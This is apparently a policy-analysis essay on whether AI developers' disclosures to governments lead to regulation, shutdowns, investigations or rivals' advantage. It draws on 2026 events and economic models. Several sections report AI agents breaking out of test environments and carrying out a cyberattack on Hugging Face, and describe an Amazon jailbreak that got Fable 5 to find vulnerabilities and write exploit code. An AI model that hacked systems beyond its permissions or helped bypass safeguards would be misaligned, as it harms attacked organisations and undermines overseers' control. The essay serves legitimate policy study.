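Some of the work had started before Mythos. In late April, the National Cyber Director's office was discussing a framework under which the Pentagon would lead safety testing of AI models used by federal, state and local governments. According to one source in Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026), this had been under way before Mythos was released. Mint reports that a White House team had spent months negotiating to increase oversight before Trump cancelled the May signing. He cancelled it only six weeks after Mythos was announced, so if "months" is accurate, the negotiations began before the announcement.

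However, the earlier testing framework was narrower than the order, because it concerned models that governments would use. The order concerned access to the most capable models before wider release, whoever the customers were. Mythos could plausibly explain the difference, because a model that finds flaws in banks' software is dangerous even if no government agency buys it.

*The Verge*'s Tina Nguyen, quoted in The Week's *AI*, gives two other reasons for the change in policy: other countries had started writing their own AI rules, and Sacks had lost his position as the president's AI czar in March. His departure can't have mattered much, since he still had enough influence in May to stop the signing.

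Officials might also have learned about the danger from another source. The Next Web reports that Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE, had shown that eight much smaller models could detect one of the software flaws Anthropic had presented as a major discovery. This suggests that attackers would have had some of the same abilities even if Anthropic had said nothing. It doesn't show that the smaller models could match Mythos overall, since finding one known flaw is easier than searching a large program for unknown ones. By early May, the White House was also dealing with OpenAI's GPT 5.5. If another company's model would have caused similar alarm within a few months, Anthropic's disclosure mainly made the order come sooner.

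The evidence suggests that Mythos affected the timing of the order and its focus on cybersecurity. It doesn't show that the private briefings alone had this effect. The officials who called Mythos a trigger referred to its preview and rollout, and Hassett spoke about models like it without mentioning a confidential report. If Anthropic had briefed officials but never announced the model, the officials would have known about the danger but faced less pressure from banks and utilities. If it had released the model widely without briefing them, they would probably have been even more alarmed.

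Lee draws a different conclusion from the same events. Trump cancelled the May signing because of the industry's objections, even though the framework was voluntary and had been designed with the industry. Lee argues that the administration's opposition to regulation outweighed a dramatic warning. Lee wrote this four days before Trump signed the order, so the claim that the disclosure had produced nothing is out of date. Lee's broader argument still fits the outcome, because the signed version was as voluntary as the draft and allowed a shorter period of access.

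### Reporting under the 2023 order

Routine reports had less visible effect than the Mythos disclosure, which was unusual. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), required developers of the most powerful models to report to the government. According to Axios, they had to submit the results of their internal safety tests. This reporting began with a Commerce Department survey in January 2024 and lasted about a year.

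No binding safety standard for AI models followed, and the department's proposal for quarterly reports never took effect. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office in January 2025. *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that a new order later that week described the old one as an obstacle to American leadership in AI. The Republican Party had promised the repeal in its 2024 platform, so the election explains it better than anything developers had reported.

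This is a weak test of whether telling a government about dangers leads to regulation. A year is not long for an agency to write a safety rule. The models of 2024 were also far less capable than Mythos, so the reports may have reassured officials more than they worried them. If so, confidential reporting could have made regulation less likely. The reports remain private, so nobody outside the government can check which effect they had.

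### The Hugging Face attack and the White House accord

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents took part in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, four days after Hugging Face had made the attack public. Officials could therefore learn of the attack without OpenAI disclosing it, which makes it a useful comparison with Mythos. They also had a real attack to respond to, rather than just a warning about what a model might do.

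The attack increased officials' fear of models operating outside human control, according to Raw Story. White House teams studied how hostile groups or foreign governments might use AI against power grids and water systems, sometimes with help from the NSA and the CIA. But Trump continued to prioritize faster AI development.

The August framework was not a response to the attack. It appeared a few weeks afterwards, but the June order had already set its deadline and its subject. The clearest response came on 29 September, when Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company agreed to four measures:

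- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure the company fixes any problems;
- an outside auditor or evaluator that carries out its own assessment;
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports.

The companies also promised to prevent their models from hacking or gaining access to systems "in unintended ways", which closely matches what happened at Hugging Face. This wording is better evidence of a link than anything in the June order. But the accord is voluntary, and none of its four measures requires a company to tell the government what its auditor found. The signatories accepted that it "may make sense" to turn the measures into law as the technology develops.

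*White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. The administration had responded to both the warning about Mythos and the attack on Hugging Face with voluntary arrangements. Even a real attack by hundreds of agents did not lead it to impose binding federal rules within ten weeks, so it probably wasn't held back by a lack of information. One more confidential test result is therefore unlikely to have changed its policy. But another administration could use the same information differently, and a developer can't take back what it has disclosed.

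### State and European law

Binding rules have come from American states and the EU. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and developers only had to start filing incident reports in January 2026, so those reports can't have caused the law. New York's governor signed the final amendments to the RAISE Act in March 2026, a month before the Mythos announcement. Illinois passed a law with most of the same definitions as California's, which suggests that its legislators worked from an existing law, whatever developers had told them.

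Developers' published test results played a part in SB 53, California's AI safety law. In 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, and asked a group of experts for advice. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cited developers' published findings as evidence that the risks were growing, and Senator Scott Wiener drew on its recommendations when writing SB 53. This is perhaps the best example of developers' openness contributing to a binding safety law, although the information was public. The effect seems limited, because the legislature had passed the stricter bill before most of those findings appeared.

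In the EU, public events influenced AI regulation more than confidential reports did. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and legislators added most of the duties for general-purpose models after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Anyone could use the chatbot, so legislators didn't need a developer to tell them in private that such models had become important.

Agencies in New York and Illinois must write annual reports from incident data, and these may provide better evidence on confidential reports. If an agency recommends a rule because of a type of incident that the public had not heard about, and the legislature adopts that rule, all three conditions for regulatory pull will be met.

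Alarm in Washington could also reduce regulation by the states. The administration wants Congress to pass a national framework that would override some state AI laws. The Daily Signal's *Administration Mulls AI Regulation Executive Orders, but Substance in Flux* (2026) quotes an industry source who said that Democrats had become more interested in negotiating after news of possible federal vetting. One anonymous source is weak evidence that Democrats would vote for such a framework. In early June, members of both parties released a draft that would create a federal framework and temporarily override certain state laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). A disclosure that helped such a bill pass might leave a developer with fewer rules than before, depending on what the federal law required.

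### Is regulation the main cost?

The cost of regulatory pull is the increase in the chance of a new rule, multiplied by what the rule would cost the developer. A single disclosure may make a rule only slightly more likely, but the rule can be very expensive. The table covers mandatory waiting periods before release of 14, 30 and 90 days, the lengths that companies and officials discussed in 2026. No American law now imposes such a wait. As in the earlier examples, a company earning $10 billion a year expects a new model to add 10% to its revenue, and the waiting period delays all of the added revenue.

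| Waiting period | Revenue postponed per model | Expected cost if disclosure raises the chance of the rule by 1 percentage point | By 5 points | By 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | $38 million | $0.4 million | $1.9 million | $7.7 million |
| 30 days | $82 million | $0.8 million | $4.1 million | $16.4 million |
| 90 days | $247 million | $2.5 million | $12.3 million | $49.3 million |

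In the earlier illustrations, reporting cost about $170,000 a year and the risk of leaked test results cost about $1 million. For a company that releases one model a year, regulation would be the larger cost if a disclosure raised the chance of a 30-day wait by more than about 1.2 percentage points. The advocate's claim is therefore plausible even if disclosures rarely lead to rules. It would fail if the new law only required another report costing $170,000 a year, because that would cost less than the risk of a leak even if disclosure were certain to lead to the law.

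The table probably overstates the cost, because government testing can overlap with the company's own and some customers would wait. If the rule applied to every developer, customers also couldn't switch to a rival that had skipped the wait.

The figures cover only the downside of regulation for the developer. The public may gain from a good rule, and some developers want regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory third-party testing in June 2026, eight days after Trump signed the voluntary order. A company that wants a rule won't see it as a downside of being open, unless the rule is much stricter than the one the company asked for.

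The routine reports that state laws require, such as quarterly summaries, seem unlikely to raise the chance of regulation much. Officials have known since at least 2023 that developers worry about cyberattacks and biological weapons, so another report confirming this will change few minds. A report that a model has acquired a new and dangerous ability could matter much more. The advocate's claim is strongest for that kind of result, particularly if the company also announces it publicly.

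### When officials find out late

A developer that keeps quiet about a danger may face a harsher response if officials discover it later. Officials will have to deal with the danger, and they may also stop believing what the company tells them. They might then replace a voluntary arrangement with a mandatory one.

A dispute over access to Mythos offers some support for this argument. According to The Spokesman-Review's *How Anthropic lost the White House’s trust*, officials said they had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations due to receive advanced access. The company later told them that about 50 more already had access. When it did not identify the new recipients for days, senior officials began to consider export controls. Anthropic then provided the names, which included a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The government imposed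 the controls in June, after Amazon reported a vulnerability in a related model.

In that case, officials used existing export powers rather than writing a new safety rule. A person close to Anthropic disputed their account, saying the company had not withheld a partner's name and that the first threat of export controls came only after Amazon's warning. The administration was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models, so it might have reacted less strongly to a late answer from another company.

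OpenAI's late notice to the Australian government about the portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, is hard to interpret for the same reason. If Australia tightened its rules afterwards, that alone would not show that the delay caused the change, because the incident could have led to the same rules even if OpenAI had reported it at once. A rule that dealt with the delay directly, such as a new deadline for telling the government, would be stronger evidence, especially if officials had not already planned one.

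Whether a company can avoid regulation by keeping a danger secret depends on how likely officials are to find out. Suppose that prompt disclosure raises the chance of an expensive rule by 5 percentage points, while later exposure of a secret raises it by 25. A company that considered only this risk would do better to disclose if the chance of exposure was above 20%. The chance will usually be higher than that for incidents with outside victims, because the victim can disclose the incident first, as Hugging Face did. An alarming result from an internal test is much easier to hide, because only a few employees may know about it and officials may never learn of it unless one of them comes forward.

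## What else might a government do with what it learns?

A safety law normally applies to every developer that meets its definitions, and legislators debate it in public before it takes effect. Governments can also act against a single company, sometimes within hours. An agency can stop the company from selling a product, demand more influence over how it releases models, give a rival an advantage, or open an investigation. In the 2024 LessWrong exchange, the commenter who answered the advocate cited such actions as one reason to doubt that safety regulation was the main drawback of openness.

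The US government took several such actions in 2026, most of them against Anthropic. They are a downside of openness only if something the developer disclosed made them more likely or more severe, so it matters where officials got their information.

### The suspension of Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and went to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government several times before the release and that the government had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*).

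Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, tested Fable 5 after its release. Its researchers found a way to prompt the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call arranged for another purpose. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos. Jassy did so the same day, adding that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every frontier model, including those of other companies.

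Officials may have been looking for such a report. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Axios reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning. It does not name them, so it is unclear whether any competed with Anthropic.

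On Friday 12 June, according to an Anthropic source quoted by Axios, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The caller cited a national security threat but gave no details. Herrera and Nolan describe the demand as a choice between fixing the jailbreak and withdrawing the models. Anthropic did neither by the deadline. Shortly after 5 p.m., it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get government approval before making either model available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national. The letter warned of civil and criminal penalties.

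US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, so the order covered many users in the United States and some of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone by about 10 p.m. Herrera and Nolan call this the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model.

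Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by the following Tuesday the two sides had reached an impasse. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day.

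Fable 5 came back with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside official testers, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and computing power for government research.

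According to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), 18 days passed between the model's withdrawal and the end of the controls. For the $10 billion company in the earlier examples, losing its new model for 18 days would cost about $49 million, almost 300 times the cost of a year's reporting. The threat of another shutdown might cost more. Investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, and the company was preparing to list its shares. A 1% fall in that valuation would be almost $10 billion. No such fall is known to have happened. Bove put the company's value at roughly $1 trillion on the day Fable returned, but noted that investors would have to consider whether the government might switch off the models again.

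Foreign customers have the same worry. Nolan quotes British and French politicians who concluded from the shutdown that their countries depended too heavily on AI that the US government could cut off.

### Anthropic's account and Sacks's

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, describes the jailbreak as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. According to the company, the demonstration it had reviewed revealed a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any bypass. No tester had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic argued that no developer could make a model perfectly resistant, so applying the government's standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe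 releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

David Sacks, the White House adviser who had persuaded Trump to delay the executive order in May, gave the administration's side on 13 June. He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way past the safeguards separating Fable from the hacking abilities of Mythos, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). By his account, officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Sacks said the administration then acted reluctantly and wanted to lift the restriction as soon as Anthropic fixed the problem.

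Sacks also used Anthropic's own warnings against it. He said the company had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon, and argued that a bypass letting people operate a cyberweapon could hardly be minor. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) quotes his accusation that Anthropic had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety".

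Whether that charge is fair depends on how serious the jailbreak was, and the evidence on that favours Anthropic. If the jailbreak gave access only to routine defensive work, Anthropic could consistently say that Mythos was dangerous and the jailbreak was not. Anthropic later tested eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and reported that all of them could produce the same exploit demonstration. Katie Moussouris, the head of a security company, told Axios that the government's response seemed out of line with Amazon's report. Neither the tests nor her opinion is fully independent, because Anthropic ran the tests itself and had given her the report. But Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

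Sacks has a better case on the refusal. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to pull the model, but a source familiar with Anthropic said the 90-minute demand came without warning. Anthropic also built a classifier against the technique in less than three weeks, so a fix was possible, though nothing suggests that it could have built one in 90 minutes. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials wanted guardrails nobody could bypass, and if those accounts are right, the officials settled for much less.

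The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. A person familiar with the matter told Albergotti that the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic said officials had never raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

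### Would silence have protected Anthropic?

Anthropic could not have prevented the shutdown by keeping the jailbreak secret, because Amazon found it and told the government. Any of Fable's many other users might have found something similar. A developer has much more control over information about an unreleased model, which few outsiders can test. Once the model is on sale, researchers, customers and competitors can report its flaws to officials, and the developer may get little chance to explain them first.

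The case also shows that telling the government about a release in advance does not protect a developer from a shutdown order. Anthropic had given notice, and American and British officials had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. None of this amounted to approval, and the officials who ordered the shutdown may not have known or cared what the testers had concluded. Openness was more useful afterwards, because CAISI could compare the old safeguards with the new ones and help settle the dispute.

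Anthropic's earlier disclosures may still have made the response harsher. Officials had already lost trust in the company because it told them late about organisations it had added to the Mythos access list. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not meet the bar set by Mythos, and Anthropic had done more than anyone to convince people that Mythos was exceptionally dangerous. If it had played the danger down, Sacks would have lost one of his arguments. But the NSA had access to Mythos and could judge its abilities for itself, and officials who found that Anthropic had understated the risk would have had a better reason to distrust it.

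The suspension also gave rivals an advantage, because Anthropic's customers could switch to models such as GPT-5.5, which could find the same flaws, according to Anthropic's evidence. There is no good evidence that officials wanted rivals to benefit, and the advantage did not last. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

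### No published standard

Ten days before the shutdown, Trump signed an executive order that ruled out mandatory licensing for AI models. The Commerce Department then required one company, Anthropic, to get approval for two of its models. When the controls ended, Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. A person quoted by Axios called the result "a de-facto licensing regime". An administration official said that any future model at the level of Mythos or above would also have to go through the government.

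The legal basis for the order was doubtful. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that Lutnick had relied on powers Congress never designed for publicly available AI systems, particularly when users only send requests to a model on the company's servers. The order might also conflict with the First Amendment, since courts have treated published code as protected speech. But a lawsuit takes months, and Anthropic was losing business every day. It complied and negotiated, so no court decided whether the order was lawful.

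Anthropic complained that governments had "no agreed-upon standard for when to act" on a jailbreak. It began drafting a scale with four criteria, working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The last column of the table applies these criteria to Amazon's technique, based on Anthropic's description of it.

| Criterion | A jailbreak scores high if | Amazon's technique |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | It lets users do much more than existing tools allow | Low, since weaker models could do the same |
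| Breadth | It works for many kinds of attack | Low, since it unlocked one kind of behaviour |
| Ease of weaponization | An attacker needs little effort to turn it into an attack | Uncertain: the prompts were simple, but only one result included exploit code |
| Discoverability | Anyone can easily find the technique | Probably high, since it resembled an ordinary request to fix code |

On this reading, Anthropic and the government could have used the same scale and still disagreed. An official who cared most about how easily people could find and use the jailbreak might have called it serious, while Anthropic would have pointed to the low capability gain. A scale would help more if it specified how to weigh the criteria and what a government may do at each level. The current proposal mainly covers what developers should do. For example, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary fixes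 for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity.

Without a published standard, a developer can't estimate how much a disclosure will hurt it. The same test result might lead to a phone call or a worldwide shutdown, depending on who reads it and how they feel about the company. The White House completed its testing framework in August but kept the thresholds secret, so this uncertainty remained.

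### Who controls the information?

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, was the developers' main technical contact in the US government, and in 2026 it lost much of its independence. Hindustan Times reports that in April the White House asked CAISI's new director to resign, days after he started. He was a former Anthropic researcher, and some officials thought the administration's feud with Anthropic was the reason. His replacement left within a few months, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, and the unit has had no permanent leader since.

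National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was among the officials who told CAISI in June to stop publishing its model assessments while the government carried out the executive order. Some officials resented his growing influence and thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI lobbied for CAISI to keep its powers. Sacks was more concerned that thorough testing by any agency would slow releases.

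By October, White House control had become more direct. CNA relays a report that Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, about six months earlier to help manage the unit. The three CAISSI officials due to move to the White House would report to Cairncross and Kratsios. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

Developers might benefit if the people who test models work closely with the people who decide whether to restrict them, because officials may then be less likely to order a shutdown over a jailbreak that their own experts consider minor. The Associated Press reports that some people also expect the unit to gain prominence and perhaps funding. Critics fear that political officials could alter or suppress its findings to please the industry. Those officials could presumably do the same to hurt a company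 they disliked.

The halt to public reports has mixed effects too. A developer whose model performs badly will be glad that the result isn't published, but a published assessment can also clear a company. The public learned of CAISI's favourable view of Fable's safeguards from Anthropic, which had an interest in reporting it. A statement from CAISI itself would have been more convincing.

A developer's information may also reach an agency that the developer is in dispute with. Anthropic is suing the Pentagon, whose chief technology officer, Emil Michael, is a member of Trump's Super Intelligence Force. There is no evidence that he has seen Anthropic's test results or misused them, but a company that agreed to work with a civilian testing unit would not have expected either to be a concern.

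In September 2026 a dispute arose over which government should see new models first, after a request for US agencies to test them before UK AISI. If each country's testers needed two weeks and worked one after the other, testing would take four weeks instead of two. For the company in the earlier example, the extra two weeks would postpone about $38 million of revenue. The two governments could avoid the delay by testing at the same time.

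The order of testing also affects who can restrict a model. If American officials went first, they could limit a release before their British counterparts had seen it. Under the Fable directive, UK AISI staff, as foreign nationals abroad, would apparently have needed American approval to keep using the model, even though UK AISI had helped to test its safeguards before release. If UK AISI were shut out, developers would lose a second opinion from the better-funded of the two bodies.

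### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

The US government can put heavy pressure on a developer without relying on anything the developer has disclosed. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted a contract that let it use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. On 3 March, after talks had failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth barred Anthropic's products from the Pentagon's supply chain under two separate laws, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Herrera and Nolan report that the government had never before labeled an American business a "supply chain risk". The administration also told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models.

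Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts and got opposite results. In August a federal judge in California found that the first was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second by two votes to one. It held that the law behind the second designation, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, did not require the Pentagon to show that a supplier meant any harm, though the dissenting judge thought it did.

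The appeals court also concluded that the designation resulted from Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term and had nothing to do with its public statements on AI safety (Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*). The California judge, working from the same facts, had found that the government was punishing the company for speaking out, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On either view, the government was not reacting to a confidential safety report. Some of the government's evidence came from its own use of Claude, Anthropic's model, which had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Developers that sell models to the government reveal a good deal about them through such use.

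The case still matters for openness because it shows what officials can do to a company that disagrees with them. The Pentagon can direct contractors in writing to remove Anthropic's products, so the company may lose business from private firms as well as the government. The Pentagon also failed to follow the procedures the law requires before a designation, which the appeals court treated as a harmless error. Another developer deciding whether to tell officials about a dangerous capability would have reason to ask how it would fare in a similar dispute.

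Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). On 10 November, a think tank aligned with Trump had filed a brief supporting the Pentagon that cited Anthropic's own statements about the threats that frontier models pose, according to Foretek's *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (2026). Sacks had used the company's warnings in much the same way in June.

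### Could the government merge the companies?

The commenter in the 2024 exchange feared that an informed government might absorb the leading companies into a national programme to advance AI faster. If a test showed that a model could win cyber conflicts or carry out AI research by itself, officials might want the technology for themselves, even if they did not think it needed safety rules.

The US government had not tried to take over the AI companies by November 2026. It had restricted models, asked for early access to them and taken closer control of its own testers, but the companies still belonged to their shareholders and competed with each other. In September, Trump asked them to police themselves.

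A takeover would also face large legal and financial obstacles. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. The Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes, and Anthropic alone would cost nearly $1 trillion at its 2026 valuation. A wartime Congress might accept that price, but in peacetime officials can get most of what they want by other means.

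After the Fable shutdown, Anthropic promised to create teams for "shared government priorities" and to set aside a significant amount of computing power for government testing and research. The promises were voluntary, and Anthropic had already worked with government testers for nearly two years. But it announced them together with the end of the controls, so it probably made them partly in exchange for getting its products back. If several developers made similar promises, the government could direct some of their research without owning any of them. This seems a more realistic danger than a merger.

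Even a remote chance of a takeover could matter because so much money is at stake. Suppose a disclosure raised the chance by one in 10,000, and a takeover would cost shareholders of a $965 billion company a tenth of its value. The expected cost would be about $9.7 million, comparable to the higher estimates for regulatory pull. Nobody knows whether one in 10,000 is close to the right figure. A routine quarterly summary would hardly change the chance, but proof that a model could run a research programme alone might change it much more.

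### Investigations and lawsuits

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reports that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, so that disclosure can't have started it.

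The companies' disclosures may, however, have affected what the FTC looked for. On 14 October it sent both companies subpoenas, as *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) first reported. The agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and planned to send demands to other organisations later, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. By then both companies had acknowledged that their agents had escaped test environments and carried out cyberattacks. An investigator who knows about an incident can ask for the emails and logs from that week, which is more effective than asking for everything.

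Walker reports that FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson has accused AI companies of trying to frighten Americans into supporting rules that would act as a "moat" against smaller competitors. A developer that warns officials about danger may therefore be accused both of making unsafe products and of exaggerating the risk to gain an advantage.

Keeping quiet offers a company limited protection from an agency with subpoena power, such as the FTC, which can demand internal records whether or not the company has reported an incident. The FTC may also treat a false public claim about a safeguard as deceptive, so a company that publishes many safety promises gives investigators more statements to check. Accurate accounts of what happened are the safest disclosures in this respect, since the agency could probably obtain the same facts anyway.

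Other parties can use the same information. On 28 September Florida's attorney general sought a temporary injunction against OpenAI, arguing that it did too little to keep its products safe. The next day a public interest law group sued the company over the Hugging Face attack. Walker notes that Florida's request cited a press report that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of potential security incidents. The companies had not made some of those incidents public.

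## When should one firm's compliance make it easier to regulate its rivals?

In the 2024 LessWrong exchange, the advocate of openness argued that a responsible company could make a reporting practice easier to impose on other companies by adopting it first. Economists have modeled the same idea in pollution control, where companies sometimes do more than the law requires. In their models, early compliance can lead to a rule for everyone, but it can also weaken the rule or prevent it, and a company that fears stricter demands may hide how easily it could comply.

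### How early compliance can lead to a rule

Regulators often don't know what a proposed rule would cost. Companies know more, but those that oppose the rule will call it expensive, and a company that expects to profit from it will call it cheap. *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance* (Denicolò, 2008) explains how a company can make its claim of low cost believable by complying before it has to.

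Suppose a rule would be worth $5 million to the regulator, and compliance would cost either $2 million or $8 million. The regulator thinks there is a 40% chance that the cost is $2 million. The expected cost is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 8 = 5.6, or $5.6 million, which is more than the rule is worth, so the regulator doesn't impose it.

One company would gain 3 if the rule bound its rivals, even after paying to follow the rule itself. If complying early costs the company 2 and leads to the rule, it ends up 1 ahead. If complying early costs 8, it ends up 5 behind. The company will therefore comply early only if the cost is 2. When the regulator sees it comply, the regulator concludes that the cost is 2 and imposes the rule.

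Denicolò's model has two companies that choose between a clean technology and a dirty one. One of them can use the clean technology more cheaply. The regulator watches what that company does in the first period and decides whether to require the clean technology in the second. Early compliance leads to a rule only under four conditions:

- the company gains from the rule even if its own costs turn out to be high, because its rivals' costs rise more;
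- the rule is worth having if compliance is cheap, but not if it is expensive;
- the regulator would not impose the rule on the basis of what it already believes;
- the company cares enough about its later profits to accept the early expense.

The first condition explains why the company can't show that compliance is cheap just by saying so. It would profit from the rule even if compliance were expensive, so it would call compliance cheap in either case.

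A company with a lot to gain may also comply to mislead the regulator. If the gain in the example were 9 instead of 3, a company with a cost of 8 would still come out 1 ahead. Denicolò finds that the high-cost company then complies some of the time, and the regulator responds some of the time. In the example, the high-cost company would comply early in two-thirds of cases, and the regulator would impose the rule after eight-ninths of the early compliance it saw. Half of the resulting rules would cost more than they were worth. A regulator should therefore be warier of early compliance when the company would gain a lot from the rule.

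### Where the gain comes from

In 1982 the economists Michael Maloney and Robert McCormick showed that companies can benefit from environmental regulation if it raises some companies' costs more than others'. Salop and Scheffman cited that work in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) and treated such regulation as one of several ways to burden competitors. They compared these strategies with predatory pricing, in which a company sells at a loss to drive out competitors. A company that raises its rivals' costs doesn't have to lose money first, and it benefits even if the rivals survive, because they produce less and prices rise. One of their examples is a mandatory product standard that shuts out rivals and costs the leading company almost nothing.

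Salop and Scheffman considered a large company that faces many small rivals. The company is sure to gain if the rule raises the price at which it can sell its current output by more than it raises its average cost. In symbols, this means

ΔMC / ΔAC > 1 + d / ((1 − m) × s)

where ΔMC is the increase in the rivals' cost of producing one more unit, ΔAC is the increase in the large company's average cost, and m is its market share. The letters d and s are the elasticities of demand and of the rivals' supply, meaning how far each responds, in per cent, to a 1% change in price. If the company has half the market and both elasticities are 1, the rivals' costs must rise more than three times as much as its own. If d is only 0.5, because customers have few alternatives, twice as much is enough.

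Denicolò's numerical example shows how large the effect can be. Two companies earn the same profit until the rule adds 0.125 to the leader's cost per unit and 0.375 to its rival's, on a scale where nobody would buy at a price of 1. The leader's profit then rises by 27%, the rival's falls by 86%, and customers pay 50% more. In a second example, the rule makes entry unprofitable for a newcomer, so the existing company keeps its monopoly.

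Reporting rules for AI developers probably offer a much smaller gain. The cost of a report is mostly fixed, so reporting hardly changes the cost of serving one more customer or the price that rivals charge. A rule that required an extra AI system to screen every request would directly raise the cost of serving each customer. A developer that had already built a cheap screening system might gain from such a rule.

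### When rivals' costs differ

In Denicolò's model, the two companies share the uncertain part of the cost, and the rival pays a known amount on top. The regulator can therefore learn about both companies' costs from the leader's behaviour. If the costs were unrelated, the regulator in the worked example would learn that the leader pays 2 but would still expect each rival to pay 5.6, so it would have no reason to bind the rivals.

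The regulator doesn't need to be certain that the rivals' costs match the leader's. Suppose there is some chance that the rivals share the leader's cost of 2, and that otherwise the regulator knows no more than before. Their expected cost falls below the rule's value of 5 if that chance is more than one in six. If the rule were worth only 3, the chance would have to be above 72%. Early compliance is therefore most likely to sway a regulator that was already close to acting.

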